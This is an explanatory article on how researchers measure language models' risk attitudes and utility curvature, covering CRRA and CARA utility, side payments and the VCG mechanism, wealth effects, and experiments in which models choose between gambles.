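# Measured risk attitudes and utility curvature of language-model agents

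## Utility curvature, risk aversion and what side payments require

A language model's measured risk attitude is an estimate of how the model trades a sure amount of money, or of some other good, against an uncertain amount. Researchers ask models to choose between gambles, split budgets, rank outcomes and name prices. They then fit a curve to the answers to estimate how much one more dollar is worth when there are few dollars and when there are many. Economists developed this method and its vocabulary to study human buyers, gamblers and investors.

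The shape of a language model's utility curve matters in practice because models increasingly work as agents, and agents that work for different people will want different things. Economists settle such conflicts with side payments, in which one party pays another to accept an outcome. The theory behind these payments assumes that the parties value money in a particular way, and it isn't obvious that language models do. Risk aversion is a poor guide to whether an agent meets this assumption, since an agent that dislikes gambles can satisfy it fully while another with an equally ordinary-looking curve violates it.

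### Utility and the value of the next dollar

A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by the order in which an agent chooses them. If an agent picks tea over coffee, tea gets the higher number. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and the theory doesn't require those preferences to be selfish. So a utility function fitted to a model's choices describes those choices but doesn't show whether the model enjoys anything.

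When outcomes are uncertain, the theory works with expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

Here A is the option, o is one of its possible outcomes, and P(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses A. An agent that follows the theory picks the option with the highest sum.

Calculating expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If "dry but carrying an umbrella" scores 5, "wet" scores 0 and "dry with free hands" scores 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. Any rescaling that keeps the order preserves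 choices between sure outcomes, but choices between gambles also depend on the size of the gaps between utilities. The only rescalings that always preserve those choices are multiplying every utility by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each additional dollar is worth less to an agent than the one before. His example was a lottery ticket that cost 9,000 ducats and had an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. A rich man has good reason to buy the ticket and a poor man doesn't, even though it pays 10,000 on average.

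Utility curvature is how the value of one more unit changes as the amount grows. A utility curve that flattens as it rises is concave. An agent that maximises expected utility with a concave curve is risk-averse. It prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, because each dollar it might win would add less utility than each dollar it might lose would take away. Economists measure this with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as a given gamble. The further the certainty equivalent falls below the gamble's average payoff, the more risk-averse the agent is.

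### One gamble, three agents

A gamble with even odds of $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral agent's utility is linear in money, so its certainty equivalent for this gamble is $50.

Now let utility be the square root of the amount. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5, and the sure amount with a utility of 5 is $25. The square root belongs to the family that economists call CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion:

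u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln x when γ = 1

The coefficient γ sets the curvature of the utility function. A value of 0 means risk neutrality, 0.5 gives square-root utility (up to a constant factor), and the values estimated in most experiments with people are a little above 1. Under CRRA, an agent's attitude to gambles over a given share of its wealth does not depend on how wealthy it is.

The other standard family is CARA, constant absolute risk aversion, where the attitude to gambles over a given dollar amount does not depend on wealth:

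u(x) = −e^(−αx), with certainty equivalent −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

E is the average over the gamble's possible payoffs X. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same $100 gamble as an example, with α at 0.01 per dollar. The average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about $38. Such an agent takes the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

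Changing the size of the prize separates the two families:

| Even odds of nothing or… | Risk-neutral | Square root (CRRA, γ = 0.5) | CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $4.88 |
| $100 | $50 | $25 | $38 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $69 |

The square-root agent's certainty equivalent is always a quarter of the prize. The CARA agent is close to risk-neutral when the prize is $10, but its certainty equivalent never exceeds $69.31, however large the prize. That ceiling appeals to people who want to make AI agents risk-averse so that humans can afford to buy their cooperation, which is the proposal behind the experiments of Dhoot and colleagues. It also means that a reader can infer very little from a CARA coefficient without knowing the stakes.

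The value an agent places on a gamble can also depend on whether x is the prize alone or the agent's total wealth. The $25 above assumes the agent has no other money. If the square-root agent already owns $1,000 and applies its curve to total wealth, the same gamble is worth about $49.40 to it, and it looks almost risk-neutral. The CARA agent values the gamble at $38 at either level of wealth. An experimenter who fits γ to a model's choices therefore has to decide which definition of x to use, because the same choices give very different coefficients under the two definitions.

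Small gambles are a poor test of curvature over total wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximiser turns down an even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even bet of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so caution over small stakes probably comes from something else, such as a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. A model's avoidance of $100 gambles is therefore weak evidence of how its price for a good would change if it became richer, and side payments depend on that price.

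### Side payments and quasilinear preferences

Suppose two research groups share a computing cluster and have to agree on one night for maintenance. Group A would pay up to $80 to have Monday instead of Tuesday, and Group B would pay up to $50 to have Tuesday instead of Monday. If they choose Monday and A pays B $60, both are better off than if they had chosen Tuesday with no payment, A by $20 and B by $10. The $60 is a side payment, which is a transfer of money, or of something that serves as money, that compensates a party for accepting an outcome.

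Haggling invites bluffing, and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the reason to bluff. Each party reports its values, the outcome with the highest reported total wins, and each party pays the cost that its presence imposes on the others. Here Monday wins by $80 to $50, A pays $50 because B would have had Tuesday if A had not been there, and B pays nothing. A's own report decides only whether it gets Monday; B's report sets the price. If Monday is worth $80 to A, A wants it at $50, and the truth gets it. If Monday were worth only $40 to A, exaggerating could win it the night, but at a loss of $10. Economists say that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy: it is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others report. (The $50 has to go to whoever runs the mechanism. If B received it, B would do well to claim that Tuesday was worth $79.)

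All of this rests on an assumption about what the numbers mean. The parties need quasilinear preferences, which a utility function of this form can represent:

U(x, m) = v(x) + m

Here x is the outcome, m is the agent's money, and v(x) is the outcome's value in dollars. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) defines quasilinear preferences in terms of choices. An agent has such preferences if it weakly prefers outcome a at price t to outcome b at price t′ exactly when v(a) − t is at least v(b) − t′. The agent's wealth is not part of that comparison, so there can be no wealth effect, which is a change in what an agent would pay for something because it has become richer or poorer.

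The maintenance example implicitly relies on this. It gives the $80 that Group A would pay without mentioning A's budget, and it keeps B's figure at $50 even after B receives A's money. Comparing $80 with $50 identifies the better night for the pair only if the result would be the same with the budgets swapped.

Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions that are often made together. The rules allow side payments if the parties may transfer money. Quasilinearity, which game theorists also call transferable utility, is a property of the parties themselves. Either can hold without the other. To show how much the rules alone can change, Kaneko and Wooders give an example in which three voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 value x at 10 each and y at nothing, while voter 3 values y at 15 and x at nothing. Without transfers, only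 two sets of payoffs are possible, (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). With transfers, the voters can choose x and voters 1 and 2 can each give 5 to voter 3, which makes the payoffs (5, 5, 10). Kaneko and Wooders warn that the name "transferable utility" is misleading, because the voters transfer money and nobody has to compare one voter's satisfaction with another's.

### Why risk aversion and wealth effects come apart

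An agent with utility f(v(x) + m), where m is money and f is strictly increasing and concave, is risk-averse, possibly very much so. Suppose it has wealth w and is offered a sure outcome x at price p, and that going without x has value zero. The agent is indifferent when f(v(x) + w − p) = f(w). Because f is strictly increasing, the amounts inside the brackets must be equal, so p = v(x). The price at which the agent is indifferent therefore doesn't depend on its wealth or on how sharply f curves.

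Applying an increasing function f to v(x) + m changes the gaps between utilities, and so the agent's attitude to gambles, but it doesn't change the order of sure outcomes. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes the same observation about the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid (the VCG mechanism for a single item). A winner's utility can be v − p or 2^(v−p), and the preferences over sure outcomes are the same. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) states that the second-price auction gives bidders no reason to lie, whatever their attitude to risk. The same is true of VCG in general. Whatever the others report, telling the truth gives the agent the largest available v(x) − p, and therefore the largest f(v(x) − p), because f is increasing.

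Now take an agent with utility v(x) + ln(m). Its attitude to gambles over money is ordinary CRRA with γ = 1, the sort of value that people show in experiments. Let the outcome add v = 0.1. The most the agent will pay solves 0.1 + ln(w − p) = ln(w), which gives

p = w × (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.095 × w

At a wealth of $1,000 it pays about $95. At $100,000 it pays about $9,516 for exactly the same thing.

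Suppose both research groups have this utility function, and each gains 0.1 in utility from getting the maintenance night it prefers. If A has $100,000 and B has $1,000, A would pay up to $9,516 for Monday, while B would accept about $105 to give up Tuesday, so side payments would lead to Monday. If the budgets were swapped, side payments would lead to Tuesday, even though neither group's preference between the nights had changed.

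Curved utility does little harm to the VCG mechanism when there are only two possible outcomes. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, found that the mechanism can work without utility being linear in money, provided the extra amount an agent would pay for one option over another stays the same however much the other option costs. They call such preferences parallel. The risk-averse utility f(v(x) + m) has this property. With only two options, every agent whose utility falls steadily with payment also has it, in the range of prices that matters.

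With a third night, honest reporting can leave an agent worse off than lying. Suppose A has $1,000 and logarithmic utility for money, with Monday adding 1.0, Tuesday 0.5 and Wednesday nothing. B values Tuesday at $300 and the other nights at zero. A honestly reports the most it would pay for each night rather than have Wednesday for free, which is $632 for Monday and $393 for Tuesday. Tuesday wins with a total of $693 against $632, and A pays nothing, so its utility is 0.5 + ln(1,000), or 7.41. If A had claimed that Monday was worth $800, it would have got Monday at a price of $300 and a utility of 1 + ln(700), or 7.55. While A still has its full $1,000, it would pay $393 to move from a free Tuesday to Monday. Its two honest reports differ by only $239 because each is a payment large enough to leave A with much less money, which makes each remaining dollar matter more to it.

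Ma and colleagues consider mechanisms that choose among at least three options and must handle all quasilinear agents, plus at least one kind of agent whose preferences are not parallel. They prove that the only such mechanisms that keep VCG's good properties (truthful reporting, no randomness, voluntary participation, no payouts to the agents, and no option ruled out in advance) are dictatorships, in which one agent picks from a fixed price list.

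That is a worst case, though, and it doesn't show how much an agent gains by lying. The gain depends mostly on the size of the stakes relative to wealth. If A had $100,000 and reported the same $632 and $393, the discrepancy that makes lying worthwhile would shrink from about $155 to about $1. Kaneko and Wooders defend quasilinearity as an approximation for transfers that are small relative to income. Kazumura and colleagues likewise call it reasonable for small payments but unrealistic for large ones, such as the sale of a mine or of radio spectrum.

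Other mechanisms work in some settings with wealth effects. If each agent wants at most one object, setting the lowest prices at which supply meets demand keeps bidders truthful, as Kazumura and colleagues explain. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) covers agents who may want several objects but find any bundle either acceptable or not. A generalised VCG mechanism works for them if they are willing to pay more as they get richer, but it fails when agents have wealth effects and more varied demands. A designer who knew that language models had wealth effects could therefore use mechanisms suited to particular settings, but not a general-purpose one.

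A CARA agent's choices between money gambles don't depend on its wealth, but its prices for goods can. They don't if v(x) sits inside the exponential with the money, as in −e^(−α(v(x) + m)), which is the f(v(x) + m) case. If the agent's utility is instead the sum v(x) − e^(−αm), its price for the good is (1/α) × ln(1 + v × e^(αw)), which rises with its wealth w. With α at 0.01 and v at 0.1, that price is $24 at a wealth of $100, $276 at $500 and $770 at $1,000. Extra dollars soon become nearly worthless to this agent, so it will give up almost all of them for anything else it values. An experiment with only money gambles cannot distinguish between these two agents, because they make the same choice in every gamble.

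### Incentives that hold only on average

VCG's robustness to risk aversion does not extend to mechanisms that guarantee only that telling the truth maximises an agent's average payoff. These mechanisms use lotteries, often because finding the best outcome exactly would take too much computation. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2012) and *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018) both point out that this guarantee assumes risk neutrality.

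The earlier gamble shows why. If a mechanism responds to a truthful report by charging $40 for an even chance at an item worth $100, a risk-neutral agent gains $10 on average. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 values that chance at $38, so reporting truthfully leaves it $2 worse off than claiming no interest in the item.

Dughmi and Peres also found a repair, in which the operator acts as an insurer and ties the payment to the outcome so that the agent's net gain is the same whatever the lottery's result. In the example, the operator would charge $90 if the agent gets the item and pay the agent $10 if it doesn't. The average charge is still $40, and the agent gains $10 for certain. This works for any concave f, even if the operator doesn't know f. The drawbacks are that money flows both ways and that someone has to calculate each agent's expected payoff, which is hard for some mechanisms. The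 repair doesn't address wealth effects, because the proof assumes that value and payment enter the same f. It also doesn't protect against agents that like risk.

Mechanisms that make honesty the best policy only on average over what the other agents might report also depend on risk neutrality. Risk attitudes can change bids in ordinary auctions too. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that, under fairly general conditions, more risk-averse bidders bid higher in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, because a higher bid reduces their risk of losing. In a second-price auction, they bid lower if they don't know what winning will be worth.

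That last case matters because the claim that VCG is safe assumes the agent knows the value of each outcome. If a job might bring in $100 or nothing, the agent is bidding on a gamble, and its price is a certainty equivalent. That price depends on f and, unless f is CARA, also on the agent's wealth.

### Five checks on a model's preferences

The theory translates into five things to look for in an agent that is going to take part in side payments.

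1. The agent prefers more money to less, and for any change of outcome some amount of money makes up for it. Kazumura and colleagues list both among the conditions that preferences have to meet before quasilinearity even comes up. Nobody can compensate a model that is indifferent to money, and a model that refuses an outcome at every price has no dollar value for it.

2. Its price for an outcome doesn't depend on its wealth. Testing this means asking for the same price at several levels of wealth. A quasilinear agent gives one answer. The logarithmic agent multiplies its answer by a hundred when its wealth grows by a hundred. A language model has no wealth except what its developers or the prompt provide, so the experimenter has to state it, and a study that never mentions wealth leaves this check open.

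3. Its prices agree across ways of asking. Willingness to pay is the most an agent would give to obtain something, and willingness to accept is the least it would take to give it up. For a quasilinear agent they are equal. The logarithmic agent with $1,000 pays $95 and accepts $105, so a gap of that order could be an honest wealth effect. If one answer is double the other on stakes that are small relative to wealth, no smooth curve of this kind will explain it. Comparing the prices of single items with the price of an exchange between them gives another version of the check, which Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, use in their audit of dollar valuations.

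4. The preference is stable. When economists prove that truth is the best report, they hold the agent's preferences fixed while they compare the truth with each possible lie. If rewording the question moves a model's price from $40 to $90, there is no one true value for it to report, and a payment that would have compensated it under one wording falls short under another.

5. Payments change behaviour. A side payment is supposed to get a party to do or accept something that it otherwise wouldn't. Answers to hypothetical questions can satisfy the other four checks without this one holding, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a case where utilities fitted to models' stated choices did not translate into better work when the models were offered outcomes they ranked highly.

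Risk neutrality is not on the list because VCG doesn't require it when agents know what the outcomes are worth to them. Mechanisms with lotteries also require risk neutrality, unless the operator insures the agents.

### Whose preference an experiment measures

"The model is risk-averse" can mean at least four different things, depending on the prompt. A default preference is what a model chooses when the prompt gives it no goal, persona or user to serve. A persona's preference is what it chooses while playing a character, such as a cautious retiree. A described user's preference is the model's estimate of what somebody else wants. An assigned goal, such as making as much profit as possible, comes from the principal, the person or company that an agent works for. When a model is given such a goal, risk-neutral choices may show only that it follows instructions and can calculate expected values.

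One study can contain several of these. The evaluation prompts in Dhoot and colleagues tell the model to imagine that it has become an artificial agent with its own bank account and can spend the money however it likes, so the choices belong to that role. The researchers also train models on a written character that declares itself risk-averse about money and computing power, and they run a separate test about money for a user. The trained character is hard to classify because it persists without a prompt after training, and so has become the default preference of a modified model. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, give the model a person's description of what they want in a flight, an apartment or a hotel and ask what that person would pay. Their results concern the described user, so a model could fail that audit even if it had orderly preferences of its own, or had none.

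Which of the four is relevant depends on who receives the money. If developers want to pay a model to cooperate, the relevant preference is the one that governs its conduct when it acts for itself. If a model bids for a company, the company's preferences have to meet the conditions, and the model has to report them faithfully. A model would fail the company if its own risk aversion affected its bids. For example, a risk-neutral company would want its model to bid up to $50 on the job that might bring in $100 or nothing, but a model that applied its own CARA curve, with α at 0.01, would stop at $38.

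## Experiments in which models choose between gambles

Experimenters who want to know how a model values money usually start with what economists call a price list. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row. The first sure amount is so small that almost any agent gambles, and the last is so large that almost any agent takes it. The agent switches somewhere in between, and its certainty equivalent lies between the sure amounts in the rows just before and after the switch.

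### From a switching point to a coefficient

Take even odds of $100 or nothing, against sure amounts of $10, $20, $30 and so on. Suppose a model gambles in the first three rows and takes the sure amount from $40 upwards. Its certainty equivalent c is then between $30 and $40. A CRRA agent finds c exactly as good as the gamble when

c^(1−γ) = 0.5 × 100^(1−γ), which gives γ = 1 − ln 2 / ln(100/c)

Putting in $30 gives 0.42 and putting in $40 gives 0.24, so γ is somewhere between the two. The other rows work the same way:

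| The model switches between… | γ lies between… |
|---|---|
| $10 and $20 | 0.70 and 0.57 |
| $20 and $30 | 0.57 and 0.42 |
| $30 and $40 | 0.42 and 0.24 |
| $40 and $50 | 0.24 and 0 |
| $50 and $60 | 0 and −0.36 (risk-seeking) |

This calculation assumes the model has no other money. If it already has $1,000 and applies its utility curve to the total, a certainty equivalent of $35 corresponds to a γ of about 13 instead of 0.34.

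The list also has no switching point that corresponds to a γ of 1 or more, however cautious the model is. At those values, the utility of ending up with nothing is minus infinity, so the agent would prefer one cent to the gamble. Gambles whose worse outcome still pays something avoid this problem.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so one pass through the list isn't enough. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ask the model about each row separately, without revealing that there are other rows. They present the two options in both orders and repeat the questions, up to 50 times each in some experiments. Then they fit an S-shaped curve to how often the model chooses the sure option and take the point where the curve crosses 50% as the certainty equivalent. They don't compute γ because they see no good evidence that models have a stable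 utility function to estimate.

*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) analyses a further difficulty with fitting CARA or CRRA to noisy choices. With CARA, adding the same amount k to every payoff multiplies all the utility differences by e^(−αk). If the chance of choosing an option depends on those differences, choices approach 50/50 as k grows, and they do so faster when α is larger. An agent with a higher α can therefore take the safe option less often than one with a lower α. The paper proves that CARA and CRRA produce such reversals under a wide range of assumptions about the noise. A coefficient fitted at one size of stakes is thus an unreliable guide to choices at another.

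### Other ways of asking

Asking the model directly for its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be exactly as good as the gamble, is quicker because one answer replaces a whole list of choices. But the model never has to choose anything, and a model that can calculate the gamble's average payoff may just give that number, perhaps with some amount subtracted. Economists who ask people this question usually add a payment rule in which they draw a price at random, and the person receives the price if it is above the stated amount and plays the gamble if it is below. This rule gives people a reason to answer honestly, but not a model that will never receive the money.

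In investment questions, the agent decides how much of a budget to put at risk. Suppose it has $100 and can put any part of it into a project that, with even odds, either returns 2.5 times the investment or loses it all. A risk-neutral agent invests everything, since each dollar invested returns $1.25 on average. With square-root utility over the final amount, the best investment is about $33, and with logarithmic utility it is about $17. Agents that enjoy risk also invest the full $100, so this choice doesn't distinguish them from risk-neutral ones.

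In a related task, the model chooses between portfolios described by the average and standard deviation of their returns. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gave such a task to twelve models and found all of them risk-averse.

The most elaborate method uses several lists of choices between gambles to estimate utility curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion together. An agent may turn down a 10% chance of $150 because each extra dollar adds less utility, or because it treats 10% as if it were 5%. A single list can't separate these explanations, but two lists with different probabilities can. A third list that includes losses measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain.

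Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, took a battery of this kind from research on people. It rests on two formulas:

v(x) = x^(1−σ) for gains and −λ(−x)^(1−σ) for losses

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]

Here σ is the curvature (the γ of the CRRA formula), λ is loss aversion, and w(p) is the weight that the agent gives to a probability p. The α in w(p) is unrelated to the α in CARA. When α is 1, the agent weights probabilities at their actual values, and when α is 0.69, it treats a 10% chance as about 17%.

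In the first list, option A is a 30% chance of 20 and a 70% chance of 5. Option B is a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of a prize that rises from 34 to 850 over fourteen rows. The second list also has fourteen rows but uses more likely prizes, and the third has seven rows that mix wins with losses. Jia and colleagues found the range of σ and α values that fit the switching points in both of the first two lists, took the middle of that range, and then calculated λ from the third list.

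### Three chat models in 2024

Jia and colleagues ran the battery 300 times on each of three models. The last column below puts the results on one scale by converting the average estimates into a certainty equivalent for even odds of $100 or nothing, a gamble that none of the models was offered.

| | Curvature σ | Probability weighting α | Loss aversion λ | Even odds of $100 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
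| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.48 | $20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.76 | 6.32 | $33 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 | $24 |
| Human sample | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3.47 | $22 |

By these numbers, all three models were clearly risk-averse, about as much as people are. σ was above zero in every run of every model.

The design favoured that result, though. The model had to name the last row in which it would take option A, without explaining, and could answer only from 1 to 13 (1 to 6 on the third list). A risk-neutral agent would answer 7, 1 and 1 on the three lists. Because 1 is the lowest answer allowed, a careless or random answer on the second or third list can only look like caution. The model also couldn't choose the same option in every row or switch back and forth, which might have shown that it had no orderly preference.

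These are default preferences, since the basic prompt described no user and no character. Jia and colleagues then asked the models to consider how a person of a given age, sex, education and so on would decide. ChatGPT's σ fell from 0.60 to 0.26, while Gemini's rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and Claude's barely moved, so measurements of default preferences and of simulated people aren't interchangeable. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) also measures simulated people, comparing their CRRA coefficients with those of real respondents, and finds a worse match when the models work in Chinese than in English.

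### Near neutrality in 2026

The models tested in 2026 mostly follow expected value. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine chat models choices between a 50/50 gamble and a sure option, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants with 90 choices each and told it to pick the option it would prefer. Five models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) chose almost entirely by average payoff, gambling at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher average and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the averages less closely. GPT-4o mini gambled on more than half of the trials where the gamble had the lower average.

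When the gamble's average payoff equalled the sure amount, eight of the nine models usually took the sure amount. This is risk aversion by definition, but it could be extremely slight. An agent that preferred safety only to break ties, and would never accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk, would make the same choices.

Mikaelson and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, got a similar picture from a different set of models. In one experiment the gambles average ten tokens, an invented currency, and the sure amount rises in steps of one token. A model that takes a sure ten over a gamble averaging ten switches between nine and ten, so a certainty equivalent of 9.5 counts as neutral. The prompt states who gets the tokens:

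| Certainty equivalent in tokens | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
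| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

When choosing for themselves, all nine models value the gamble within one token of its average payoff, and only Opus 5 is reliably cautious. The 2024 estimates imply that ChatGPT-4-Turbo would value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at about 4 tokens, compared with an average payoff of 10.

Some of that gap probably comes from the method, since Jia and colleagues forced a quick answer inside a lopsided list. But the models have also changed. Mikaelson and colleagues used one method on several generations of OpenAI models and found that the newer ones came closer to risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

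Older models could mostly calculate expected value, but they more often chose against it because of the story around the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify more than 13,000 answers that went against expected value. For most of the models tested, old and new, at least 93% of these answers included an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. Newer models tend to calculate without discussing the scenario: among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with it rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

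Frontier models that play no-limit Texas hold'em against each other have recognisable styles, from conservative to aggressive, and mostly keep them when their opponents change. The two measures of style are how often a model chooses to join a hand and how readily it raises before the shared cards appear. Both depend on the model's skill and its beliefs about its opponents, so an aggressive style can't be converted into a value of γ.

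The sources agree that when models depart from expected value, they mostly do so on the cautious side, but the size of the effect varies between studies. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model, while Mikaelson and colleagues found next to none in most of theirs when the models chose tokens for themselves. The results differ most for Llama 4 Maverick. Marks and Vollberg found that it took only 32% of the gambles that had the higher average payoff, and none of their formulas based on money fitted its choices well. When it chose tokens for itself, the same model leaned slightly towards risk.

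### Curvature that the choices don't show

Marks and Vollberg also fitted separate curvature exponents for gains and losses. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and lower values give more curvature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has exponents of 0.97 for gains and 0.91 for losses, while Gemini 3 Flash has 0.34 for both and Llama 3.1 70B has 0.22 for both. Going by these exponents, the value of extra money falls much faster for Gemini than for Claude.

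This fit uses only choices between a sure zero and a gamble with a gain G and a loss L. If gains and losses have the same exponent a and losses carry no extra weight, the agent accepts when G^a is greater than L^a, which is true exactly when G is greater than L, whatever a is. The exponent therefore barely affects which bets the agent prefers. It mostly affects how consistently the fitted agent chooses as the amounts grow.

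With the fitted values, Claude and Gemini would accept an even chance of losing £5 for nearly the same possible gain, about £5.46 for Claude and £5.63 for Gemini. If Gemini's 0.34 were the curvature of its utility for gains, it would value even odds of £10 or nothing at about £1.30. It would then turn down nearly all the gain-only gambles in the experiment, but Gemini 3 Flash is one of the five models that almost always took the better bet.

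Loss aversion is easier to estimate from mixed gambles, and the models show little of it. The fitted weights on losses range from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with roughly 2 in studies of people. A weight slightly above 1 can result from how a model breaks ties. In a second experiment, framed as stock trading, the two models that Marks and Vollberg tested often followed expected value almost perfectly and declined whenever the possible gain equalled the possible loss. Any loss weight a little above 1 reproduces that pattern, so Marks and Vollberg don't interpret those estimates.

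Steep curves did appear when the models rated how good or bad each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When they rated one outcome at a time, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.2, a prize ten times as large is rated only 58% higher. Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the curves were nearly straight, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98.

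The ratings didn't reliably predict choices better than the money amounts did. An experimenter who treated the ratings as utilities would conclude that money has sharply diminishing marginal value for these models, but they choose almost as if its marginal value were constant.

### What refusing small gambles would imply

If a model does turn down small gambles consistently and by a clear margin, utility curvature over total wealth is a poor explanation, as *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) explains.

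An agent that turns down an even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 values the next $110 no more than the last $100, so each dollar gained is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. If the agent would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar falls at least this much again with each further $110. After a gain of $1,100, a dollar is worth at most 39% of what it was, and after $11,000, less than a ten-thousandth. No gain, however large, is worth more to this agent than the $1,100 just below its current wealth.

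With each $110 the agent loses, by contrast, the next dollar becomes at least a tenth more valuable to it, so losing $1,000 lowers its utility by more than 1,500 times the value of a dollar at its starting wealth. The agent must therefore refuse to risk $1,000 on a 50–50 bet, however large the prize.

The result is absurd even if the agent turns down the small bet only while its wealth is below $300,000. At $290,000, it must still turn down a bet with even chances of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

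One reply to this argument is that no sensible agent would refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. Another is that the utility curve applies to the prize alone. This avoids the argument's conclusion, but the curve then doesn't describe how an agent's risk attitude changes as it becomes richer, which is what a mechanism designer wanted to measure.

The argument applies fairly strongly to models. In their experiment with dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 values a gamble with even odds of $5 or $15 at about $9.50. Giving up $9.50 for that gamble amounts to an even bet of losing $4.50 or gaining $5.50. An expected-utility maximiser that was at most indifferent to this bet at every level of wealth would have to refuse an even bet of losing $20 or winning any sum, however large. But with the largest sums in the same experiment, Opus 5 in effect accepts even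 bets of losing about $3.5 million or gaining $6.5 million.

### Larger stakes and unstated wealth

That experiment is the best evidence on whether stakes matter. Mikaelson and colleagues scaled a gamble up from an average of $10 to an average of $10 million. The gamble always paid either half the average or one and a half times the average, with equal probability. At each size, they offered the model 41 sure amounts as alternatives, 50 times each. The prompt gave the expected value and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues report only the discounts; the γ columns below come from applying the CRRA formula to the prize alone.

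| | Discount for risk at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Implied γ at $10 | Implied γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral at every size.

CARA fails badly here. The α that fits Opus 5 at $10 is about 0.04 per dollar. An agent with that coefficient would value an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at $5,000,017, but Opus 5 values it at about $8.5 million. CRRA over the prize does better but still fails because it predicts the same percentage discount at every size.

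Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) over total wealth can produce a discount that rises with the stakes. An agent with some savings is nearly risk-neutral about a $10 gamble and becomes cautious once the stakes are large compared with its wealth. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly fits this pattern. For the other three models, a 5% or 10% discount at $10 would mean that they act as if they owned a few dollars. Their discounts should then level off long before the stakes reach millions, but Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive rise.

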